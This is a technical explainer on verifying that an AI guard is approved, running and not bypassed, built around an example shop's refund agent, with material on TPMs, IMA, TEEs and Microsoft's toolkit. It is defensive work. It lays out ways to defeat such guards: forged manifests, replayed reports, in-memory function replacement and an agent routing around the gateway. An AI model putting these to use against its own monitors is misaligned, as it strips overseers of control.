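# Verifying at startup that an AI guard is available and unmodified

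## What would have to be verified about an AI guard at startup?

An AI guard is a runtime component, separate from the AI model it supervises, that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Some guards filter prompts, and some check a model's replies before a user sees them. Others sit between an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) and its tools. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of how to identify AI agents and hold them to account, describes guards of this last kind as policy enforcement points, which intercept an action before it reaches the service that would carry it out and either allow or block it. Developers want guards because the same model can behave differently on the same input, so nobody can know in advance what an agent will do. A startup check is any verification of the guard that finishes before the supervised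 system may act.

A shop might run a customer-service agent that reads customers' emails and has tools for looking up orders, sending replies and issuing refunds. Its tool calls go first to a gateway, which has three parts. A program forwards or refuses each call. A plain-text policy file holds the rules, which require a human's approval for refunds above $200 and allow replies only to the address on the order. A classifier, a small machine-learning model, estimates whether each outgoing reply contains another customer's personal data. The payment system requires a secret key with every refund, and a separate key service releases that key to the gateway at startup.

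### Five claims in one

When someone at the shop says "the guard is on", they are usually making five claims: the gateway is the approved version, it is running, its verdicts are correct, every tool call passes through it, and its policy is good enough. Any one of these can be false while the other four are true.

An engineer investigating a slow response copies a private build of the gateway onto the server and forgets to remove it. The build stays up, applies the $200 limit and receives every call. But the reviewers approved a different program, and what they established about it may not be true of this build.

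The guard can also fail when the right files are on the disk. If the classifier needs more memory than the server has, the gateway crashes while loading it, and calls to the gateway's address get no reply. If the shop's system is designed to fail closed, it blocks actions when the guard gives no valid answer, so refunds stop and customers complain. If it is designed to fail open, it allows those actions, and replies go out without the classifier checking them. Two of the shop's five claims then no longer hold after a single crash, because actions bypass the gateway as well. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) favored failing closed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their design principles include "fail-safe defaults", under which a system grants access only when access is explicitly permitted.

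It is harder to verify that the guard's verdicts are correct. Suppose reviewers missed a bug in the approved program, which compares refund amounts as text instead of as numbers. Text is compared one character at a time, so "1000" comes before "200" and a $1,000 refund passes a $200 limit, even though the policy file is fine and every call goes through the gateway. A known-answer test, which uses an input whose correct verdict the tester has fixed in advance, might miss the bug too. For example, a trial refund of $300 would be correctly refused. The classifier will miss some cases even without a bug, as every classifier does, so for that part of the gateway "correct" can only mean an error rate that somebody has decided to accept.

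Complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, means that every relevant action passes through the guard. It fails at the shop if a developer adds a tool for issuing gift cards and connects it directly to the agent because the gateway has no rule for gift cards yet. It also fails if an old copy of the payment key sits in a file the agent can read. In both cases the agent can bypass the gateway, even though the gateway correctly allows or blocks every call it receives.

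Finally, the policy file caps each refund at $200 but doesn't limit how many refunds a customer can get. The agent issues fifty $199 refunds to the same account, and the shop loses $9,950 even though the guard is approved, running, accurate and never bypassed.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Attestation directly addresses only the claim that the gateway is the approved version. Attestation is signed evidence that another party can check to see what a machine has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body for internet protocols, published the paper as RFC 9334.

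A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing 200 to 2000 in the policy file would produce an entirely different hash, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. A hash of code, configuration or data, recorded at loading, is called a measurement, and the measurement that the approved version should produce is its reference value. The shop would need reference values for the program, the policy file and the classifier, because a change to any of them changes what the gateway blocks.

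Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) explicitly apply this to AI guards in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public review draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies. They propose that the machine hash system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when it loads them, and compare the results with a stored baseline. They also advise developers to keep such rules in separate files. If the refund limit were written into the source code, only the hash of the whole software package would cover it, so the shop could see from a mismatch that something in the package had changed, but not that it was the refund limit. They judge hashing at boot too slow for AI models with more than 100 gigabytes of weights, and rely instead on a form of encryption under which altered weights fail to decrypt.

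A hash contains no secret, so somebody who had swapped the policy file could report the old hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over a message and hands out a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If the private key exists only inside a protected chip on the gateway's machine, a report that somebody typed by hand will fail the signature check.

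A signed report can be genuine but out of date. A dishonest operator could record Monday's report, swap the policy file overnight and present the same report on Tuesday. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only a signed report that includes it. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a matching nonce shows only that the machine signed the report after the nonce was created. The values in the report may have been measured long before. For example, a machine can measure the policy file at 8 a.m. and sign that measurement together with a new nonce at noon.

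The software that measures the guard must also be measured. This is usually done in a chain, where code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core, each before starting the next. Nothing measures the first component in the chain, which is called the root of trust. It is usually hardware, and people assume it works correctly without checking it. In practice, its manufacturer vouches for it. Security chips called TPMs and isolated execution areas called TEEs can both serve as the root of trust.

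The root of trust is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the security of the whole system. At the shop, this base consists of the processor, the operating system, all three parts of the gateway, the key service and the network rules that keep the agent away from the payment system. It should not include the agent, because the shop installed the gateway to constrain the agent. If the refund limit holds only while the agent cooperates, the shop is relying on the agent for security, and the agent is part of the trusted computing base.

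### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation among three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values under a written policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on the result. At the shop, the attester is the machine that runs the gateway, the verifier is a server that the security team controls, and the relying party is the key service.

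A startup check would begin with the gateway's machine booting and measuring the program, the policy file and the classifier as it loads them. The verifier sends a nonce, and the machine returns a signed message containing the nonce and its measurements. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares each measurement with its reference value, and signs a result. The key service uses this result to decide whether to release the payment key. The result can reach the key service in two ways. In the "passport" arrangement, the machine (the attester) collects the result from the verifier and presents it to the key service (the relying party). In the "background-check" arrangement, the key service receives the raw evidence, forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back.

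Under RFC 9334, a relying party treats an attester as non-compliant by default and grants access only after it receives an authentic and satisfactory result. Startup therefore fails closed. If the verifier is unreachable, the key is not released, just as it would not be after a failed comparison.

The check depends on the judgement of whoever supplies the reference values, and only the shop can supply them for its policy file. If the security team approves a policy file with no cap on repeated refunds, its hash will match on every boot. Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness. In their example, hostile text has taken over an agent, and a TEE still runs the corrupted agent because its guarantee is that the running code is the code that was loaded. A TEE will likewise run a guard that has a bug.

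Evidence in the RFC's sense can, however, include telemetry and configuration as well as hashes, so a machine could attest that the gateway's process exists, or that a network rule blocks the agent's direct route to the payment system. Such evidence helps with the claims about running and about complete mediation, but only indirectly, because a list of network rules proves complete mediation only to someone who already knows every route the rules should cover.

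### The reference monitor

The idea of a guard that sees every action is much older than AI agents. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the United States Air Force on computers whose users held different security clearances. His panel worried that a user with legitimate access could write a program to get past the operating system's controls. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements this idea: it must be tamperproof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete.

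He then checked GCOS III, a commercial Honeywell operating system, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple sort of reference monitor. But most of GCOS III ran in a privileged state in which the hardware suspended that check, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

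Anderson's requirements correspond to some of the five claims about the gateway. "Always invoked" means complete mediation. "Tamperproof" demands more than being the approved version, because attestation can reveal that somebody altered the gateway before it loaded, while a tamperproof gateway would have prevented the alteration. Being "small enough" would give people grounds for believing that the verdicts are correct, but this requirement is hard to meet with an AI guard. The shop's program and policy file might run to a few thousand lines, but the classifier consists of learned numbers, often many millions of them, which are harder to read than instructions. Anderson wrote that when a team tests a system by trying to break into it and fails, all anyone can conclude is that the system's security is unknown. Passing startup tests leaves the correctness of a classifier's verdicts unknown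 in much the same way, because no set of test emails covers everything a customer might write.

Two of the five claims have no counterpart in the three requirements. Anderson assumed that an outside authority supplied the list of permitted actions, so the monitor did not have to judge whether the policy was good. He also assumed that the hardware worked or tolerated faults, that users were reliably identified, and that the machines had adequate physical protection. The requirements do not ensure that a monitor keeps running.

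### Who might defeat the guard

How much a startup check is worth depends on who is trying to get round it and on what they can already reach.

| Who | Access assumed | What it could do to the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Can email the shop, reach its public interfaces, intercept some network traffic and perhaps tamper with a software package that the gateway uses; has no account on the shop's machines | Plant instructions for the agent in an email |
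| Careless or dishonest operator | Controls the machines: can stop and start them, edit disks and reroute traffic | Switch the gateway off to fix a problem and forget it, or replay an old report |
| Insider | Holds valid credentials for releasing software, and perhaps for approving reference values | Get a weakened policy file approved |
| The supervised agent | Chooses every tool call and its contents; can use any other tool, file or key within its reach | Find a route to the payment system that avoids the gateway |
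| Plain faults | Need no access and have no aim; can strike any component | Exhaust the memory that the classifier needs |

Most of these assumptions follow the adversary model of Spina and colleagues. Their operator is a malicious employee of the cloud provider, or an attacker with the same privileges, who fully controls the host machine and its network. The shop's own administrators may have nearly as much control. Spina and colleagues also include another customer on the same physical server, who may learn secrets through flaws in the shared processor. Their model does not treat the agent itself as an adversary.

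In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) separated external threats, which must first gain access to a system, from the malicious user, who already has it. He declined to distinguish foreign spies from disgruntled employees because he considered arguments about motive futile. The same approach suits an AI agent, since a model hijacked by an email, a model pursuing its own aim and a model that has misread its instructions may all send the gateway an identical call. The agent's credentials won't reveal a hijacking either, because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, they remain valid throughout.

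Anderson also observed that users pose a greater threat the more freedom they have to write programs. Confining them to fixed transactions reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because they can still probe for flaws with nonsense parameters and unexpected commands. The shop's agent is similarly confined by its short list of tools. If it were given a tool that runs arbitrary code, it would be like the users Anderson considered most dangerous, those who can write their own programs.

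An insider who can approve reference values poses a different problem, because every signature and comparison will pass. Spina and colleagues limit this for operating systems by letting the vendor's reference values override the customer's. No vendor can vouch for the shop's own refund limit, so a second person inside the shop would have to approve it. Their framework excludes denial of service, such as an operator stopping the machine, because the hardware protections it builds on cover only confidentiality and integrity. A host can always shut a guard down or deny it processor time.

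## Can a guard check its own integrity?

The simplest startup check runs on the gateway's own machine and needs no special hardware. Before the gateway starts, a small program hashes the gateway's files and compares the results with a manifest that lists the expected hash of each file.

### From manifest to refusal

The shop makes the manifest on its build server, the machine that assembles each release. A script computes a SHA-256 hash of each approved file and writes the file names and hashes into the manifest. The build server signs the manifest with a private key that never leaves the server. The gateway's machine then receives the release, the manifest, the signature and the matching public key.

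At startup, the checker verifies the signature, hashes every listed file and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. It should also check for unlisted files, because an extra file can change what a program loads. If everything matches, the checker starts the gateway. Otherwise it exits with an error, and the gateway never requests the payment key from the key service.

These checks protect only what the manifest covers, and much of the code that runs comes from third-party libraries rather than the gateway itself. Awesome Copilot's *agent-supply-chain*, a published recipe for checking AI plugins, hashes the files in a plugin's folder but skips some directories, including `.venv` and `node_modules`, where Python and JavaScript projects usually keep their libraries. It also skips `__pycache__`, where Python keeps compiled copies of source files. By default, Python runs a compiled copy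 if the size and modification time recorded in it match those of the source file. An attacker can therefore change the program by planting an altered compiled copy, without changing any source file's hash.

The policy file needs an entry, and the classifier needs separate entries for its weights, tokenizer and threshold. The weights are the numbers the classifier learned. The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece the number that the classifier learned for it, so the wrong tokenizer would feed scrambled text to the right weights. The threshold is the score above which the gateway blocks a reply. If somebody raises it from 0.8 to 0.99, many more leaks will get through with the same weights.

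Some settings aren't in the release, such as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. One might put the gateway into a test mode that allows everything. Another, `PYTHONPATH`, adds folders where Python looks for libraries, so it can make Python load a different library without changing any listed file. The checker can hash these variables too, if it first writes them out in a fixed order.

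Remote endpoints are harder to verify. If the shop rents its classifier from another company, the manifest can cover only the address that the gateway calls and the model name that it requests. The company could replace the model behind that name, and every hash would still match.

The shop could also hash the agent's system prompt, model name and list of tools at the start of each task. This would reveal the gift-card tool that a developer connected directly to the agent, unless that developer could also approve the new hash.

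### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced open-source software that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy before they run. The toolkit includes an integrity check much like the shop's, and Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* describes it in detail.

A component called IntegrityVerifier hashes the source files of 15 Python modules. It also hashes the bytecode (the compiled code that Python executes) of four functions, which evaluate policies, resolve conflicts between policies, add entries to the audit log and check whether an agent's identity card is verified. A running program can replace a function in memory without changing the file on disk, and a bytecode hash can reveal this.

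Microsoft's example attack rewrites a policy function so that it always returns "allow". The verifier should catch this, but it might miss a change made only in memory to a smaller function that the policy function calls. Python can also store constants separately from the instructions that use them, so a hash of the instructions alone could miss a new refund limit.

The 15 modules on the published list don't include the integrity checker itself, policy files, or `agent_os.policies`. In the simplest setup that Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* recommends, developers load the policy evaluator from `agent_os.policies`, so an installation with that setup could pass all 15 file checks with an altered evaluator.

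If the user names a manifest file that doesn't exist, the command-line tool stops with an error. If the user names no manifest, the verifier skips the comparison and passes as long as it can import every module and find its source file. Microsoft reasonably suggests this as a quick test that the software is installed. But when the tutorial's sample pipeline finds no manifest, it hashes the files on disk, saves the hashes as the new baseline and records integrity as passed. Someone who altered the policy engine and deleted the manifest would get a pass, and later runs would compare the altered files with their own hashes.

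Plexsphere's *Integrity Verification* documents the same behaviour in unrelated software, where a file with no expected hash passes the check and its current hash becomes the baseline. Plexsphere also offers a setting that treats a missing hash as an error, and a guard that fails closed needs a setting like this.

The toolkit's compliance check is weaker than its integrity check. The command `agt verify` covers ten controls based on a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. In basic mode, it imports one module per control and looks for a component with the expected name, but doesn't test whether any tool call passes through that component. In one of Microsoft's examples, an automated build service installs the toolkit and then runs the command on the same machine. The resulting grade describes the build machine, which may have no agent on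 it.

A deployment with nine of the ten controls gets an A. Microsoft's sample script for blocking bad deployments checks only the grade, so it would allow a deployment that lacked PolicyInterceptor, the component listed as the defense against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads). The `agt verify` command would return a failure code in that case, but the script doesn't use it.

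If a developer adds Microsoft's toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any policy files, it allows every action by default, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* calls this "import-only governance" and credits the finding to an outside security team, Periculo. The recommended remedy is strict mode, which denies any action that no rule allows. When Microsoft wrote its list of limitations, it was still building a startup warning for missing policies.

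An evidence mode comes closer to what the shop needs. The deployment writes a file that lists its loaded policies, whether they deny by default, its registered tools and its package versions. With the `--strict` option, the check fails if this evidence is missing or weak, which would catch the forgotten policy files. But because the deployment writes the evidence itself, an altered deployment could write false evidence.

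### Why a hash is not a signature

Microsoft calls the result of the compliance check a "signed" attestation, but the only protection the tutorial describes is a SHA-256 hash of the result's contents. Since computing this hash requires no secret key, an operator can change "passed: false" to "passed: true" and attach a hash of the new text, which will match when an auditor recomputes it. The old hash would expose the edit only if the auditor had a copy the operator couldn't change, but a comment in Microsoft's sample code advises storing the hash alongside the attestation.

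A signature would prevent the edit if the operator didn't have the private key. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' tool decisions, uses a signature scheme called Ed25519, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check a receipt offline. According to Microsoft, the toolkit's release files already carry Ed25519 signatures, so compliance results could be signed without new cryptography. Someone would still have to decide who holds the private key, because if it sat on the gateway's machine, the operator could sign a false result with it.

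A hash or signature protects only the fields it covers. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines a hash for each entry in the toolkit's audit log, but in version 1.0 the hash omits the field that records which policy version was behind a decision. An operator who had briefly installed an older, weaker policy could rewrite that field afterwards, and the entry's hash would still match. Microsoft warns readers not to rely on the field for detecting tampering and plans to include it in the hash in version 1.1.

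The package was at version 4.1.0 in June 2026. Microsoft's *agent-governance-toolkit* labels it a public preview, so the checks may have changed since. Microsoft's *Changelog* contained only a notice that documentation was coming, not a list of changes. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment, reports that version 4.0.0 added key management in a TEE. That could prevent an operator from obtaining a signing key, but it doesn't by itself turn the compliance hash into a signature.

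### The circularity argument

Suppose a dishonest operator at the shop edits the policy file to set the refund limit to $2,000. The checker will detect the new hash, but the operator can generate a new manifest from the altered files, edit the checker so that every comparison succeeds, or replace the checker's report with one that reads "PASSED". None of these needs more access than the operator used to edit the policy. Adding the checker to its own manifest wouldn't help, because an altered checker can report any hash for itself.

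This is the main objection to self-checks, and I know of no software answer that generally works against an operator who controls the machine.

That objection is much weaker for mistakes. A self-check catches the private build the engineer left on the server, a half-finished download, and a classifier file from the wrong release, because none of these mistakes alters the checker.

The supervised agent poses a threat somewhere between an honest mistake and a dishonest operator. The self-check can be useful against an agent whose account can't write to the gateway's files or control its processes. But Microsoft describes its toolkit as application-layer middleware, without the isolation that an operating system or hardware provides. When the guard and the agent's tools share one Python process, code in that process can replace functions in any module, including the one that checks integrity.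 An agent with a tool that runs Python code there could disable both the guard and its checker. Microsoft recommends adding containers and network rules underneath the toolkit.

### Moving the checker or its key elsewhere

Signing the manifest with a key held on the build server stops the operator from creating a valid new manifest, but they can still remove the signature check from the checker or replace the public key with their own. They can also reinstall an old release. Last year's manifest has a valid signature and matches last year's files, including any bug that the shop has since fixed. To refuse old releases, the checker needs a minimum version number that the operator can't lower.

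PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, publishes hashes that the shop's operator can't alter. Microsoft's page there lists a SHA-256 hash for each file in the toolkit's release. Those hashes cover a small package that installs the toolkit's other components, which are separate packages with their own files. The hashes can't cover the shop's policy file.

A read-only image packs the gateway's files into one unit that running programs can't write to. Linux can also check each block of the image against a tree of hashes when reading it. This works well against an agent or a compromised program with ordinary privileges. But an administrator can still start the machine from a different image, and the image doesn't include environment variables supplied at startup.

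The shop could instead run the checker as a separate process under its own account, so that an attacker who controls only the gateway's account can't edit it. An attacker who controls the operating system could still edit the checker, but may not need to. The operating system handles every file read, so it can give the checker the approved policy file and the gateway a different one. Moving the checker to another machine doesn't solve this if it still relies on software on the gateway's machine to report the hashes, which is the problem hardware measurement addresses.

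### Using time as evidence

Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues (2004) designed *SWATT* to avoid the circularity of self-checking on small embedded devices by timing the device's answer, without special hardware. The verifier sends a nonce, which the device uses to choose a long sequence of memory addresses. The device then combines the contents of those addresses into a checksum. The verifier computes the expected checksum from its own copy of the approved memory and times the reply.

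Malicious code could save a clean copy of whatever it overwrote and read from that copy whenever the sequence reached an altered address. Because it can't predict the sequence, it has to check whether each address was altered before reading it, which takes time. On the simple processor the researchers used, their best attack was about 13% slower than an honest run. If an honest device takes 10 seconds, the altered one takes about 11.3, and a longer sequence widens the gap.

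*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) extended the idea to ordinary computers. A timed checksum first establishes that a small piece of checking code is intact. That code then hashes a chosen program and starts it. The method assumes that the verifier knows the exact processor, that nobody can write a faster version of the checksum code, and that the machine can't get the answer from a faster computer.

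Attackers can also avoid the per-address test. *A Generic Attack on Checksumming-Based Software Tamper Resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes an attack that works because processors can handle reading memory as data separately from executing it as instructions. An attacker who controls the operating system can make the same address return the original bytes when a program reads it and altered instructions when the processor executes it. A guard that hashes its own code in memory would then compute the right hash while running the altered code.

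*On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates attacks on software attestation. One attack moved the malicious code into data memory during the check and restored it afterwards. Another compressed the legitimate code to make room for malicious code. Perrig and van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, disputed that the attacks broke their schemes.

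Some later results are more encouraging for timing. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah and colleagues (2012) built a system similar to Pioneer that detected altered code across ten network links, even though the attack added only 1.7% to the running time. They also stressed that attackers may hide their changes before a measurement begins. The shop has a more basic problem if its gateway runs on a rented cloud server. Other customers' work affects the timing, the provider may change the processor, and an operator may well have a faster machine available to compute the answer.

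### What a cryptographic module must do when a test fails

FIPS 140-3, the standard that the United States and Canada use to validate cryptographic modules, requires a module to complete pre-operational self-tests before it outputs any data. One of these tests checks the integrity of the module's software or firmware, and the module must first run a known-answer test on the algorithm used for that check. At the two highest of the standard's four security levels, the integrity test must use a digital signature. A module that can let data through unencrypted must also test the mechanism that controls this bypass, and it must test any other functions critical to its security.

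When a test fails, the module must indicate the error and enter an error state, in which it may not perform cryptographic operations or output data. Microsoft's IntegrityVerifier instead returns a report, and the calling program determines what happens next. The shop could copy the FIPS rule by setting up its gateway not to forward calls or request a payment key if it fails its check.

FIPS 140-3 doesn't remove the circularity, since a rewritten module could skip its own tests. Many software modules use a keyed hash for the integrity test and keep the key in their own code, where anyone able to alter the module can also find it. The test is good at catching corruption and accidental changes, and the same is true of a self-check on the shop's gateway:

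| Change at the shop | Does the self-check catch it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer leaves a private build on the server | Yes |
| The classifier file is incomplete | Yes, if the manifest covers the weights |
| Somebody edits the refund limit or the classifier's threshold | Yes, if the manifest covers the files that hold them |
| A library changes | Only if the manifest covers dependencies, including compiled copies |
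| Code replaces a function in memory before the check | Only if the checker also inspects that function in memory |
| An environment variable turns on a test mode | Only if the manifest covers environment variables |
| An operator alters a file and generates a new manifest | Only if the checker requires a signature from a key held elsewhere |
| An operator restores an old signed release | Only if the checker enforces a minimum version |
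| The provider replaces a rented classifier | No |
| An operator alters the checker or forges its report | No |
| Reviewers approve a policy that is too weak | No |

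## How can an outside party verify what was loaded?

An operator who controls the gateway's machine can alter its operating system and any checker running on it. The shop's security team therefore needs a record of what the machine loaded, kept where the operator can't rewrite it. A TPM keeps such a record in a security chip or protected firmware, and a TEE keeps one using processor features.

### Secure boot and measured boot

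When the gateway's machine starts, the processor first runs firmware stored on the motherboard. The firmware starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. System software then starts a container, which packages the gateway's program with the libraries it needs. Finally, the gateway reads its policy file and loads its classifier.

Secure boot controls the first few steps. The firmware stores a set of public keys and starts a bootloader only if one of those keys verifies its signature, and the bootloader applies a similar check to the kernel. This keeps unsigned code from running, but the checks happen entirely on the machine, so the key service gets no evidence of what was loaded. Secure boot also accepts any version that the vendor has signed and not revoked, which may include an older kernel with a known bug.

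In measured boot, each component hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to the TPM. A machine with an altered kernel still starts normally, because measured boot doesn't block anything, but its TPM holds the altered kernel's hash, so a remote verifier can refuse to approve the machine.

An altered bootloader could send the TPM a false hash for the kernel, but by then the firmware has recorded the altered bootloader's hash, and the bootloader can't remove it. The root of trust has to include the firmware's first code as well as the TPM because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself. If an attacker replaces that first code, the replacement can send the approved hashes for everything that follows.

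### How a TPM combines measurements

A TPM has 24 platform configuration registers, or PCRs, according to Intel's *TPM Event Logs*. Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. Apart from a reset, the only way to change one is to extend it, as the firmware company 3mdeb (2020) explains in a guide to checking these values. For the registers that record the boot, a reset requires restarting the machine. Extending follows one rule:

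new register = H(old register || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end. If the register starts at zero and the machine loads the gateway's program, policy file and classifier manifest in that order, the register takes three values in turn:

R1 = H(0 || program)
R2 = H(R1 || policy file)
R3 = H(R2 || classifier manifest)

A SHA-256 value is 64 characters long, so this example uses a toy hash. Suppose every measurement has two digits, and H joins two measurements into a four-digit number and returns the remainder after dividing by 97. The approved policy file has the measurement 58. Somebody then raises the refund limit in the file from $200 to $2,000, which changes its measurement to 12.

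| File loaded | Register with the approved policy | Register with the changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Program (41) | 0041 leaves 41 | 0041 leaves 41 |
| Policy file (58 or 12) | 4158 leaves 84 | 4112 leaves 38 |
| Classifier manifest (73) | 8473 leaves 34 | 3873 leaves 90 |

The final value is 90 instead of 34, even though the program and the classifier are the same. Loading the approved files in a different order, with the classifier manifest before the policy file, would also change the register's final value, to 64.

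With the toy hash, an operator could hide the change by extending the register again with the measurement 55, which returns it to the approved value because 9055 also leaves a remainder of 34. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement for SHA-256.

### Measuring the gateway's files with IMA

Measurements by the firmware and bootloader usually stop at the kernel and the files it needs to start. systemd, the software that manages startup on many Linux machines, has four components that send measurements to the TPM, including its boot menu and disk-encryption tool. But these measurements don't cover a gateway's policy file unless the operator sets that up.

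The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can continue the chain. When a program or user opens a file that IMA's rules cover, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to a log and extends a PCR, usually PCR 10. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the first entry is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which links the log to the boot measurements.

IMA also has an appraisal feature, which denies access to a file if its signature or hash is wrong. Appraisal resembles secure boot, while IMA's measurement feature resembles measured boot. Appraisal works without a TPM or a verifier, so an outside party can't use it alone to verify what was loaded.

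The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* describes a built-in set of rules called `tcb`. Under these rules, IMA measures programs when they run, libraries when a program loads them as code, kernel modules, and files that root (the administrator account) opens for reading. The gateway should have its own account with fewer privileges, but IMA would then skip the policy file and the classifier's weights, because the gateway reads them as data and isn't root. If the gateway is written in Python, IMA would skip the Python modules it imports for the same reason. The shop would need to add rules for all these files.

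A container needs its own check. Spina and colleagues use the SHA-256 hash of the container image's manifest, which lists the hashes of the image's contents. This hash covers the libraries and compiled copies inside the image, which a manifest of the gateway's own files could easily miss. It doesn't cover a policy file the shop adds or environment variables it sets when the container starts.

IMA can't always record what a program read. If one program has a file open for writing while another opens it for reading, the contents may change during the measurement. IMA then writes zeros in the log in place of the hash, and the verifier has to decide whether to reject the machine. IMA also doesn't detect changes made in memory after a program has opened the file.

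### The quote and the verifier's checks

The verifier can't read the TPM directly, so it sends a nonce and asks for a quote, a signed statement about chosen registers. According to Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote*, the quote includes data supplied by the caller (here, the nonce), counts of resets and restarts, the TPM's firmware version, the list of registers covered and a hash of their values.

A verifier can rarely check PCR 10 by storing the expected final value and comparing it with the quote. Many programs start at once on an ordinary machine, so they open files in a slightly different order on each boot, and the final value changes even if every file is approved. The comparison could work for a few files loaded in a fixed order, but the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* estimates that reasonable rules produce about 5,000 entries at boot, and that the log can grow to 100,000 over time.

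The machine therefore sends the log along with the quote. The log is an ordinary file that an operator could edit, and the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* quotes a specification that says not to trust it on its own. The registers show whether it is complete and unaltered. The verifier makes its checks in this order:

1. It checks a certificate showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, and confirms that this TPM is in the gateway's machine. A manufacturer's certificate alone would be just as valid for a stranger's computer.
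2. It checks the signature on the quote.
3. It checks that the quote contains the nonce it just sent.
4. It checks that the quote covers every register the chain uses. A genuine quote of an irrelevant register would pass the first three checks.
5. It replays the log, starting from the registers' reset values and extending them with each entry in turn, and compares the result with the quote.
6. It compares the entries with its reference values, and confirms that every file it requires has an entry.

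In the fifth step, the log may contain a few more entries than the quote covers. IMA adds each entry to the log before extending the register, and the TPM may sign the quote between the two operations. The IMA documentation recommends replaying the log until the result matches the quote and then discarding the remaining entries.

A verifier that checks only for unapproved hashes would pass a machine whose IMA rules didn't cover the policy file, because the log would contain no policy hash to reject. It would also pass a machine that sent its quote before the gateway had opened the file. The gateway should load everything first, then request the quote, and only then request the payment key.

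The verifier should also check that each hash is the one expected for that file name. Suppose the shop has approved a policy with no refund limit for its test environment. An operator could copy that policy to the gateway's machine under the live policy's name, and its hash would still be on the shop's approved list. IMA records the name along with the hash, so a verifier that checks both would reject the copy.

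Linux lets an operator start a second kernel from the first without restarting the hardware. The registers then keep their old values, so the operator cannot clear the record this way, and the verifier needs the logs from both kernels.

### What a TEE measures at launch

The two main kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE) are enclaves, which usually hold a single program, and confidential virtual machines, which hold a whole operating system. Both protect their memory from the host machine's operating system, which the operator controls.

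When the host creates an enclave with Intel's SGX, it adds the program's starting memory piece by piece. As it does, the processor hashes each piece's contents, its position, and whether the program may write to it or run it. AMD and Intel processors that support confidential virtual machines similarly hash the memory that the host loads before the virtual machine first runs. The hardware includes the resulting hash, called the launch measurement, in a signed report. The report also has a field that software inside the TEE can fill with a nonce or other data. A certificate chain links the signing key to the manufacturer.

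A launch measurement doesn't cover anything the TEE loads later. A virtual machine's starting memory may contain only firmware, with the kernel, container, policy file and classifier still on disk. Two machines whose policy files set refund limits of $200 and $2,000 could therefore have the same launch measurement.

The shop could put the policy file into the starting memory, so every policy change would produce a new launch measurement. Or it could continue the chain of measurements inside the virtual machine, where the firmware measures the kernel and IMA measures the files. A virtual TPM can store these measurements. TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, also has a few registers for them, which follow the same update rule as a PCR.

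In an enclave, the gateway can hash its own policy file, combine the hash with the nonce, and put the result in the report's free field. This is much stronger than a plain self-check because the launch measurement identifies the code that computed the hash. An operator who altered that code to give a false hash would also change the launch measurement.

### MITRE's platform and image evidence

MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, by Spina and colleagues, divides evidence into layers. The platform layer covers the TEE and its firmware, the image layer covers the software loaded inside it, and a third layer covers behavior after startup. Version 0.9.6 was open for comment until August 31, 2026, and its requirements may change because the working group planned to use the comments in its next revision. The draft specifies what a system should do and leaves the implementation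 to others, so it isn't evidence that the whole design works in practice.

Platform evidence includes the launch measurement, the boot measurements, the firmware version and whether debugging is off. The verifier has to check debugging separately because an enclave in debug mode can have the correct launch measurement while the host reads and changes its memory. If the classifier runs on a graphics processor with its own TEE, that processor needs its own report. If the shop requires this evidence, a machine with eight such processors fails when any one of their reports fails.

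Spina and colleagues acknowledge that platform evidence proves only that the software runs inside a genuine TEE. A key service that checked only this evidence would release the payment key to any gateway in a genuine TEE, including one with no refund limit.

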